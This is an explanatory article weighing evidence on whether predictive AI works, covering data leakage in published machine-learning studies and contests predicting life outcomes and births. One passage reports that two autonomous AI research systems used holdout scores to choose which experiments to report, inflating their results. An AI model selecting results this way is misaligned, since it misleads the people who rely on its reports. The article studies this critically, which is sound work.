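# Does predictive AI work? The evidence from data leakage and the prediction of life outcomes

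## What is claimed about predictive AI and how accuracy is measured

Predictive AI means models that use data about a person or case to predict a future outcome, usually to inform a decision. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, employers to screen applicants, lenders to price loans, and child-protection agencies to choose which families to investigate. These models have little in common with generative AI such as chatbots and image generators, and many use decades-old statistical methods.

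Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that predictive AI largely does not work for predicting what will happen to an individual person. They base this on re-analyses of published machine-learning studies, which found errors that inflate the reported accuracy, and on contests in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes and did poorly. They have worded their claim in several ways, and how well the evidence supports it depends on the version.

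### The wording of the claim

The earliest and most exact version of the claim is in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a 2019 talk in which Narayanan sorted uses of AI by how much progress they had made. Perception, such as recognizing faces or transcribing speech, had made genuine and rapid progress. Automated judgment, such as spam filtering, was imperfect but improving. Predicting social outcomes, such as re-offending, job performance and which children are at risk, was "fundamentally dubious". Narayanan's main claim was that AI in this last group is "not substantially better than manual scoring" based on a few facts about the person. Narayanan called this falsifiable and offered to revise it if contrary evidence emerged.

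That claim is comparative, so prediction could still be of some use. Narayanan recommended scoring rules like penalty points on a driving licence, which are a crude forecast of accident risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in their later book, *AI Snake Oil*, writing that predictive AI "often does not work at all". In a passage of the book reprinted by Spike (2024) in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they say they will show that it "not only does not work today but will likely never work". They can hardly mean this literally. The same passage counts forecasts of machinery failure as predictive AI, but the reason they give, that human behavior is hard to predict, doesn't apply to machines. They also grant that broad statistical patterns can be useful, for example that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans.

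Narayanan and Kapoor make narrower claims elsewhere. In *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they define predictive AI as AI used to make decisions about people and say they are "broadly negative" about it. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering, in *‘AI Snake Oil’*, that the difficulty of prediction "doesn't mean we should never use it". Their chapter summary in the same newsletter distinguishes weather forecasting, which has improved steadily, from predicting life outcomes, pandemics and the success of books and films.

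The claim worth testing is that AI cannot predict individual social outcomes well and does little better than a simple formula. Either part could be true without the other. In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, a mostly friendly review, Collins (2026) complains that the book reports how well age and prior offences alone predict re-arrest but never recommends a free, transparent rule based on them. Narayanan's 2019 talk did recommend such rules, which suggests that he at first objected to complexity and secrecy as much as to prediction.

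The claim also matters to a dispute over whether AI's current harms come mainly from systems that fail or from systems that work. If tools for hiring and bail do not predict what their buyers think they predict, requiring proof that a tool works would prevent much of the harm. But that requirement would not stop a tool like the insurer Allstate's pricing model, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as likely to raise revenue while singling out older customers for steep price increases.

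### The argument against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues including Narayanan, is the fullest academic statement of the position. It coined the term "predictive optimization" for the use of machine learning to produce rules that make decisions about individuals by predicting future outcomes.

College admissions illustrate the definition. A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, and selects applicants on that basis, meets it. A rule that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, because it uses no machine learning. Nor does a model that imitates admissions officers' past choices, because it makes no forecast, or one that ranks high schools by how their graduates fare, because it makes decisions about schools. Software that sends police patrols to particular areas also falls outside the definition,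 though it was on Narayanan's 2019 list of dubious uses.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages to see how common the practice is, including newspaper search results, papers from a leading machine-learning conference and descriptions of prediction contests. They found 47 likely uses and chose eight to study closely, based on how much the decision matters to the person and how widely the system is used. The eight include COMPAS, which scores defendants before trial, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment, and HireVue, which assesses job candidates. The developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues judge them by those promises and raise seven objections.

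- **Prediction is not intervention.** A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring will not change that. The decision can also alter the outcome: a higher bail amount may itself make re-offending more likely.
- **The target is a stand-in.** Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests.
- **The training data come from a different population.** A lender observes repayment only among people who received loans.
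- **Social outcomes resist prediction.** Some causes go unobserved, and some acts happen on the spur of the moment.
- **Errors fall unevenly on groups.** Where two groups have different rates of the outcome, a model whose risk scores are equally reliable for both will in general produce different false positive rates.
- **People cannot contest the result.** Explanations and appeals cost money, which eats into the promised savings.
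- **People adapt.** Applicants stuff their résumés with keywords once they know that software reads them.

Only the objection about social outcomes concerns how accurate prediction can be. Most of the others would apply even to a very accurate model. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals were sending those patients to intensive care, so using the score to decide who needed less care would have done harm.

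Kleinberg and co-authors had argued that many policy problems require only a forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case of this kind in their own search, and that finding the best action always required some knowledge of its effects.

They then checked each objection against each of the eight systems and found at least some evidence that it applied in all 56 combinations. From this they infer that the flaws come from the way such systems are built, so a new system will probably share them. They also assume that a system which exercises power over people must at least achieve its own stated goals to be legitimate. Until now, they say, civil society has had to demonstrate harm one system at a time. They would instead presume a system illegitimate until its developer answers the objections,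 and they supply 27 questions for this purpose. The presumption is weaker where little is at stake, as in their example of a travel agency choosing whom to send holiday offers, and stronger where the state imposes a burden on someone who has no alternative.

This is a reasonable case for demanding evidence, but a poor guide to how often these systems fail. The eight systems were chosen for their importance, not at random, and an entry in the grid records that a flaw is present without measuring its size. Many entries, including all seven for the life-insurance tool Velogica, rest on what the researchers call partial or circumstantial evidence, which can mean research on a similar system or their own reasoning. They attribute this largely to developers' secrecy, which may well be right, but the size of the problem remains unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *AI cannot predict the future.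 But companies keep trying (and failing)*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that such applications "overwhelmingly fail to work as promised" goes beyond what the grid can show.

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht objects that the proper test is whether predictive AI beats the human decisions it replaces. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The remaining question is whether the alternatives are in fact worse.

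### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"Predictive AI does not work" can mean that published accuracy is inflated, that no one can predict some outcomes well, or that systems used to make decisions about people fail at their purpose. Testing each of these claims requires a different kind of study.

Re-analysis tests whether published accuracy is inflated. Researchers take the data and code of a published study, correct any mistakes they find and run the model again. A large drop in accuracy shows that the original figure was wrong, but not how predictable the outcome is, because the corrected model may still be good or someone else may build a better one.

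Prediction contests provide evidence about how predictable an outcome is. Under the common task method, many teams predict the same outcomes from the same data, and the organizers score them all on the same unseen cases. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used this method in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They point out that when every team does badly, the result is hard to blame on one researcher or one technique. They also stress that their results apply directly only to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of families.

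Only a study of a system in use can settle whether it serves its purpose, ideally by comparing the results with what would have happened without it. Such studies can be hard to find. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) knows of no vendor of hiring software that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance, as opposed to whether it is biased. The lack of audits is a good reason to doubt those products, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict job performance.

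Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a study can overstate its accuracy even when the outcome is fairly predictable, and a weak predictor can still be useful if the alternative is choosing at random.

### Measuring accuracy

A model with thousands of inputs can fit the cases used to build it almost perfectly just by picking up chance patterns in them, which researchers call overfitting. To guard against this, they build the model on one set of cases, the training data, and measure its accuracy on holdout data, which they don't use to build it. Salganik and colleagues gave contestants the outcomes for half of the families. They used part of the other half for a running leaderboard and kept the rest sealed until the contest ended.

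For outcomes measured on a scale, such as grades, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for holdout case i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. The upper sum is the model's squared error, and the lower sum is the squared error from guessing the average every time. A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as accurate as guessing the average, and below 0 if they are worse, which can happen when patterns learned from the training data don't hold for new cases.

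Suppose exam marks average 65 with a standard deviation of 15. Guessing 65 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 15², or 225. A model with an R² of 0.2 cuts that by 20 percent, to 180. The typical error in marks is the square root of this figure (the root mean squared error), and it falls from 15 to about 13.4, a cut of only 11 percent. In general, the typical error shrinks by a fraction of 1 − √(1 − R²), so halving it requires an R² of 0.75.

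The same R² of 0.2 looks more useful if the task is to rank people. Collins, the source of these marks, notes that under certain assumptions it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual outcomes. The tenth of students whom the model ranks highest would then have an average mark of around 77. If a school used the model to pick out the tenth of students who most need help, it would find close to 30 percent of them, compared with 10 percent by picking at random. The forecast for any one student would still be imprecise, but the ranking might help a tutoring program with few places choose whom to admit.

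For yes-or-no outcomes, the share of correct predictions can mislead. If 6 percent of families face eviction, predicting "no eviction" for everyone is right 94 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, but there is no agreed threshold for a good score. COMPAS ranks 64 percent of pairs correctly, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider only slightly better than a coin flip, while Collins replies that it is nearly two pairs in three.

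Researchers can also compute R² for yes-or-no outcomes, by scoring predicted probabilities against outcomes coded 0 and 1, but the scores tend to look low. Suppose again that 6 percent of families face eviction, and that a model correctly flags a tenth of families as having a 24 percent risk, while the rest have a 4 percent risk. The flagged families are six times as likely to face eviction, and the AUC is about 0.66, but the R² is only 0.06. Because 76 percent of the flagged families will not be evicted, the model's usefulness depends on what happens to a family once it is flagged. R² also depends on how common the outcome is, which makes scores hard to compare across outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* discusses this problem.

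To judge whether a complex model was worth building, which none of these measures shows, researchers compare it with a deliberately simple benchmark model. The idea comes from meteorology, where forecasters compare their models with the rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, define skill as the R² of the complex model minus the R² of the benchmark.

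Skill depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Salganik and colleagues had an expert pick four variables for theirs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Cantrell and colleagues had hundreds of outcomes, so they had a computer pick the single variable most closely related to each. For height at age 15 that variable was sex, which gave an R² of 0.33, against 0.62 for the best complex procedure, a skill of 0.29. Adding height percentile at age 9 to the benchmark raises its R² to 0.62 as well, which removes the complex procedure's advantage.

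A holdout score can also overstate a model's accuracy. If researchers try hundreds of models and report the best holdout score, part of that score is luck. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind in their results, since they used the same holdout cases to choose the best of 160 submissions and to score it. Cantrell and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the model on one portion of the data and scoring it on another. Neither using holdout data nor choosing the model on separate data helps if there is data leakage, which happens when holdout cases are included in training or an input encodes the outcome. A model can then score very well on its holdout data and still predict poorly for new people.

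## Re-analyses of published studies: how data leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage is a spurious link between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by the way researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. Because the link is absent from the cases the model is meant to predict, leakage can make even a holdout score misleading. Similarly, students who see exam questions beforehand get higher marks that no longer show what they know.

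In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered the evidence on how widespread data leakage is. They examined research that uses a machine-learning model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, and excluded commercial products. They also re-analyzed a group of studies on civil war to see whether the published claims still held after the errors were corrected.

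### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, in three groups. Four of the types arise when researchers fail to keep holdout data separate from training data. Some researchers have no holdout data and score the model on the cases they used to build it. Some process all their data before splitting it, for instance by filling in missing values from patterns in the whole dataset. Others use the whole dataset to choose the model's inputs, so the choice already reflects the holdout outcomes. Sometimes the same case appears in both the training and the holdout data.

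Another type of leakage comes from inputs that the model should not have, often because they follow from the outcome or stand in for it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that tried to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its model reached an AUC of 0.87 on records from a later year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos pointed out in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021) that five of the model's six most important inputs were blood-pressure drugs. The model may largely have been finding people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet show it, which a doctor could do from the prescription alone. Chiavegatto Filho and his colleagues could not compute a corrected score themselves and asked the original researchers for one. In their own example, they predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter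 intensive care, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when they removed one such input, whether the patient was on a ventilator.

The remaining three types arise when the holdout cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. Holdout data may be older than the training data, so the model has learned from information that would not have been available when the prediction was made. The two sets may also be related. In a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue samples, both sets contained samples from the same patients, so the score did not show how well the model would do with new patients. Or the holdout cases may be unrepresentative, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

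Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count unrepresentative samples as leakage. The earlier view is understandable, because the autism model may well be as accurate as reported on clear-cut cases, and the mistake is to claim the same accuracy for everyone.

### The survey of affected papers

To count the papers affected by leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan relied on reviews and critiques by researchers who had found it in their own field, rather than checking hundreds of papers themselves. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 papers.

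They describe the 2023 total as a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same errors, which makes systematic searches difficult. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, where many errors are hidden. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they also call the later total "a vast underestimate", because in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the studies sampled.

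The list gives some support for this. Twenty of its 41 entries report both how many papers the reviewers checked and how many had problems. Across those entries, 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent, had problems. The share ranges from 15 percent in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. More than a quarter of the 560 come from one review of legal studies, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

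These findings don't show how common leakage is across science, because researchers are probably more likely to audit a field where they suspect problems, and a review that found no leakage would not be on the list. The totals also depend on judgment. In a 2022 preprint of their study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but in their running list they count 16.

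Most of the affected papers come from medicine, biology and computing, and few concern the social outcomes, such as re-offending or job performance, that Narayanan and Kapoor consider hardest to predict. The survey is a good reason to distrust reported accuracy in general, but it is only indirect evidence about a tool like COMPAS. Kapoor and Narayanan do mention a case in which leakage exaggerated the accuracy of a similar tool, a model for predicting child maltreatment.

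### The civil war studies

Political scientists long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to explain why past civil wars broke out. More recently, several papers reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, could forecast civil war far better, in some cases almost perfectly.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on predicting civil war published between January 2016 and May 2021. Only 15 both focused on prediction and tested it on separate data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. They checked the code of all 12, corrected any errors they found, and reran the affected analyses. Four papers had errors, and these were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

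The most instructive error is in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95 percent of the values in their holdout data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The team filled these gaps together with those in the training data, using a method that also took the outcome into account. The filled-in values for each holdout case therefore depended on whether a war had begun, and the random forest could use them to infer the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed this mechanism in a simulation, where the model appeared more accurate as they deleted and refilled more values in this way.

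Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) then reused the dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. They gave their models inputs that recorded the war itself, such as another research team's count of civil wars in progress. The four failures therefore come from two mistakes, so they are weaker evidence about the field's habits than four independent failures would be.

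| Study | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (share correct) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In Wang's study, the advantage of complex models fell from 0.14 to 0.01 after correction. The models in the study by Kaufman and colleagues still scored high after correction, but they predicted whether a war was under way in a given year, and most wars last longer than a year. Kapoor and Narayanan found that predicting the same outcome as the year before was right 97.5 percent of the time, and none of the corrected models did better.

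It is probably not just chance that the errors were in exactly those four papers. Leakage can raise a simple model's score too, but a complex model can exploit it better, so leakage tends to produce the advantage that these papers reported. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest in their AI as Normal Technology post that researchers look for mistakes when a model does badly and accept the result when it does well, which would make errors that raise a model's score more likely to be published.

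The criticized researchers have said little publicly about the corrections. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) replied to earlier critics of their paper and revised their code. Kapoor and Narayanan later re-analyzed the work and found the same error in the revised version. They thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for responding to drafts but don't say whether any of them accepted the findings.

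The corrected results support the conclusion that complex models add little to decades-old formulas. The comparison even favored the complex models, since political scientists had designed the older formulas to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models from Wang's study on data from before 1988 and tested them on later years, the best logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 and the best complex model had 0.77.

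But an AUC of 0.8 is well above chance. The much lower figures for Muchlinski and colleagues are weak evidence of how predictable war is, because almost all of the holdout data was missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn against measuring accuracy on such data. They also say on their Princeton University page that a failure of this kind means the evidence for a claim falls short, or the claim holds in fewer circumstances than the researchers asserted, but does not prove the claim wrong. Narayanan adds that his own applied work has had several such failures.

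Models are also hard to compare because civil wars rarely begin. In one of the 12 papers, by Blair and Sambanis, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks. The model's AUC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without reporting such uncertainty. With so few wars to test on, a complex model could have a modest real advantage that nobody could detect.

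The civil war study is therefore much more consistent with Narayanan's 2019 claim that AI is "not substantially better than manual scoring" than with the later claim that predictive AI often does not work at all. The study is about countries, so its results cannot be used to settle either claim for individual people.

### How much each type of leakage matters

A count of affected papers doesn't show how much each leak affects measured accuracy. To measure this, Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, typically with about 1,900 cases each. Roth analyzed each dataset correctly, then again with a deliberate leak, and compared the AUCs.

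| Deliberate leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling inputs, or similar processing, before the split | at most 0.005 |
| Choosing inputs on all the data, with few inputs | 0.001 |
| Choosing inputs on all the data, with many inputs for the number of cases | 0.018 |
| Ignoring time order, in 14 datasets with real dates | 0.023 |
| Picking the best of 10 models on the holdout data | 0.040 |
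| Picking the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |
| Copying rare cases before the split, 2,000 cases | 0.069 |
| Copying rare cases before the split, 50 cases | 0.247 |

A random seed is a number that determines the random steps in a model's training. Changing it makes the model no better or worse on average, so reporting only the best of ten seeds inflates accuracy by chance. This inflation shrinks as datasets grow, and Roth found almost none at 5,000 cases.

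The figures for picking models and seeds are probably too high. Roth compared the best of ten models with one chosen at random, so part of the rise comes from real differences in model quality. Roth estimates that this part is small with 2,000 cases but makes up most of the rise with 10,000. In a second experiment in the same paper, the rise from picking seeds was only 0.016 with random forests and zero with logistic regression, which involves no random choices.

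The type of leakage in a paper is not enough to determine how wrong its result is. Processing data before the split, which textbooks warn against, did almost no harm in Roth's tests. Muchlinski and colleagues made the same kind of error, and their AUC fell by 0.30 when it was corrected. Their error mattered more because their method of filling in missing values used the holdout outcomes directly and had to supply nearly all of the data, whereas rescaling an input reveals almost nothing about those outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan also class copying rare cases before the split as a processing error, and Roth found that it does serious damage, especially in small datasets.

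So correcting the leaks would hardly change the results of some of the 648 affected papers, while others would lose most of what they claim. Roth's experiments cannot show how many papers are in each group, because they used artificial leaks in clean benchmark data and left out inputs that give away the outcome, which may be the most damaging kind of leak. Even a small leak can matter when a paper compares models. An extra 0.04 can easily make a model appear better than a benchmark model, though it will not make a useless model look excellent.

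### Recent audits and remedies

Two recent audits found that basic errors remain common. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 frequently cited studies based on a public database of records from one American hospital. Of the 92 that predicted something about a patient's current stay, such as death in hospital, 37 used diagnosis codes that staff finalize only after discharge. The database's own documentation warns against using the codes this way. Ramadan and colleagues built models that used only these codes, and the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.97. The most predictive codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 studies without the codes, so nobody knows how much each one overstates its accuracy.

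In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers, published from 2019 to 2023, on predicting which parts of a program contain faults. They found that 24 did not test the model on separate data and another seven left this unclear. They saw no sign of improvement over the five years. However, the sample ends in the year Kapoor and Narayanan published their study, so it cannot show whether their warnings have had any effect. In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan expected things to get worse before they got better.

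As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" for any model whose accuracy supports a scientific claim. Researchers must answer 21 questions, arguing that they kept training and holdout data apart, that every input is legitimate, and that the holdout cases represent the cases their claims cover. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers, though they already knew the errors when they tried it.

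They later led a group of 19 researchers who drew up REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that covers leakage and other common mistakes. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 post in the same newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, gives the example of researchers who declare a model fit for clinical use without evidence that it works outside the conditions of the original test. Even if the reported accuracy is right, it doesn't support that conclusion.

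Both remedies depend on honest and competent answers, which others can check only if they have the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) showed how much access to the code matters by testing two AI systems that carry out research and write it up without human help. Neither system trained on the holdout data, but both used holdout scores to decide which experiments to report, which is close to the selection that Roth found so damaging. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for this and other flaws, it was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the finished paper, hardly better than guessing, and 74 percent when it also had the code and the record of the work.

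Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend the common task method, in which researchers never see the holdout outcomes, because this makes leakage much harder to introduce.

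## Prediction contests: how well life outcomes can be predicted

A contest run by the common task method lets teams use any technique but scores them all on the same unseen cases, so the techniques can be compared fairly. Salganik and colleagues argue that this also makes a high score credible, since a team cannot overfit to outcomes it has never seen.

A contest measures how well the entrants could predict an outcome with one dataset in a limited time. The outcome might be more predictable with other data, so the best score is closer to a lower bound on its predictability than an upper bound.

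### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, and it deliberately included a high share of unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Over time they also interviewed teachers and the children, and visited homes to test and measure the children. In 2017 they had collected the age-15 answers but not yet released them to outside researchers, which let Salganik and colleagues, including Narayanan, run a five-month prediction contest.

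Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. The task was easier than a true forecast, in which nobody's outcome is known yet, because the training data included age-15 outcomes for other families.

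Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes, according to *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024). An R² of 0.19 means that the winner's typical error for grades was only 10 percent smaller than the error from guessing the average for every child. The four-variable benchmark model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

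The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries barely improved accuracy. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes: very high or very low grades, or eviction. Aid programs would often want to find these families. Even with a low R² for a rare event like eviction, a model could still rank families usefully by risk.

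Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the time between the predictors and the outcome, the data and the social group. They would rather have tested the administrative data that agencies use, but legal and privacy rules make such data hard to obtain. They also withheld genetic and geographic information from the teams for privacy reasons. All six outcomes were self-reported, so inaccurate answers may explain some of the apparent unpredictability.

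The result is also awkward for social science, since researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues offer several ways to reconcile that research with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand children's lives poorly, or prediction may be a bad test of understanding. For example, one can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any individual's wealth. A third possibility is that existing knowledge is correct but doesn't explain why individual lives are hard to predict.

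### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

The Challenge's organizers chose only six outcomes, which might have happened to be hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They automated the modeling rather than holding a contest, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome by combining 17 kinds of model with different ways of preparing the data and choosing variables. On the outcomes the Challenge had also covered, their procedure did about as well as the winning teams.

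The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The median skill over a one-variable benchmark was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06.

Some outcomes were far more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, about 0.6 for height and 0.53 for household income. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about parents and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. This difference remained for questions that were new at age 15, so it can't be due only to interviewers having asked parents many of their questions in earlier years. Scores that combine several answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, probably because random noise in the answers partly cancels out.

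The low median is weaker evidence against predictive AI than it seems. Cantrell and colleagues took their outcomes from whatever the survey contained, including how many school days a week the teenager ate breakfast and whether an interviewer found the home dark inside. Few courts or lenders would want to predict these. Household income matters much more to them, and its R² of 0.53 over six years is a clear exception to the claim that social outcomes cannot be predicted well.

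Cantrell and colleagues also list reasons why their results may not carry over to systems in use. They predicted six years ahead, while social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months. Their sample was small, and they have so far used only half of it (2,121 families), keeping the rest for a final check. They used standard techniques like those in the Challenge and left out newer ones, such as models trained in advance on many different tables of data. A researcher who concentrated on one outcome might also do better than an automated procedure. However, their test was easier than real use in one respect, because the training and holdout families belonged to the same generation. A working model must predict for later years, when the patterns may have changed.

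### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch contest called PreFer tested whether much more data and newer methods would improve predictions. Using data up to 2020, teams had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Salganik and Kapoor, reports the results.

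The contest had two parts. In the first, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a national survey with more than 30,000 variables, covering subjects such as health, values and plans to have children. The sample was small, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data and 395 in the holdout data. In the second part, 12 teams used register data, the administrative records that a government keeps on its whole population. The training data covered about 4 million people and included their income, jobs, education, housing, family, and links to neighbors and colleagues, but teams could not use medical records.

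Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model correctly identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55 percent and a recall of 64 percent, so its F1 was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64), or 0.59. About 150 of every 1,000 residents had a child. The model would predict that about 175 of the 1,000 had a child. It would be right about 96 of them and wrong about 79, and it would miss the other 54 residents who had a child.

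| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register: demographic benchmark | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Register: best model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Survey: demographic benchmark | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Survey: stated intentions only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Survey: best model | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

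The demographic benchmark uses a few facts such as age, education, partnership and existing children. Sivak and colleagues note that the best models had three times its F1, but this exaggerates their advantage. The benchmark predicts a birth only when it estimates the chance at above 50 percent, which it rarely does, while the best register team chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1. Predicting a birth for everyone in the register would give an F1 of 0.26, higher than the benchmark's 0.19. In the register data, the gains in R² and AUC, which don't depend on a cutoff, are smaller but still substantial. In the survey, the best model's gain in R² is as large as its gain in F1, because the demographic benchmark did hardly better than guessing the average.

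In the survey, a model that used only people's stated intentions did better than 62 percent of the entries, but the best model raised R² from 0.38 to 0.53. That gain is much larger than Cantrell and colleagues found for most outcomes, and it is evidence against a general rule that complex models add almost nothing. The estimate is rough because the survey's holdout set was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the best F1 runs from 0.68 to 0.83.

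Sivak and colleagues call these results moderate. Births are clearly more predictable than most of the outcomes in the American studies, though the time horizon was also shorter. Some of the births required little foresight to predict, since people who had a child in early 2021 were already expecting in 2020, and the survey question on intentions recorded current pregnancies. The later in the three years a child was born, the smaller the share of parents the best register model identified.

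Two teams tried techniques from generative AI on the register data. One trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 19 million life histories written as sequences of events, much like the earlier model life2vec. The other turned each person's records into a short biography and trained a language model to predict births from it. Both models scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which combined many decision trees and used about 100 hand-picked variables.

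This was a limited test of language models. The team used a small open model, kept each biography to about three pages because computing power was limited, and added a tree-based model's prediction to the text. The team attributes most of the score to that prediction, and a version without it did worse in the team's own tests. The contest therefore shows that a language model gave no advantage under tight constraints in 2024, but it is weak evidence about what a much stronger one could do now.

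The best register model scored 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues trained it on a sample as small as the survey's. Adding more people improved its score little beyond about 100,000. They report that the survey model also improved little beyond about 1,000 people, but they could test it only up to 1,688, too few to show whether a much larger survey would help.

The kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The survey's higher F1 comes partly from its larger share of new parents, 22 percent against 15 percent. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the two best models on the same people, the survey model had the smaller squared error, 0.09 against 0.12, though it was trained on a tiny fraction as many cases. Much of its advantage came from survey questions about people's intentions. Without them, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

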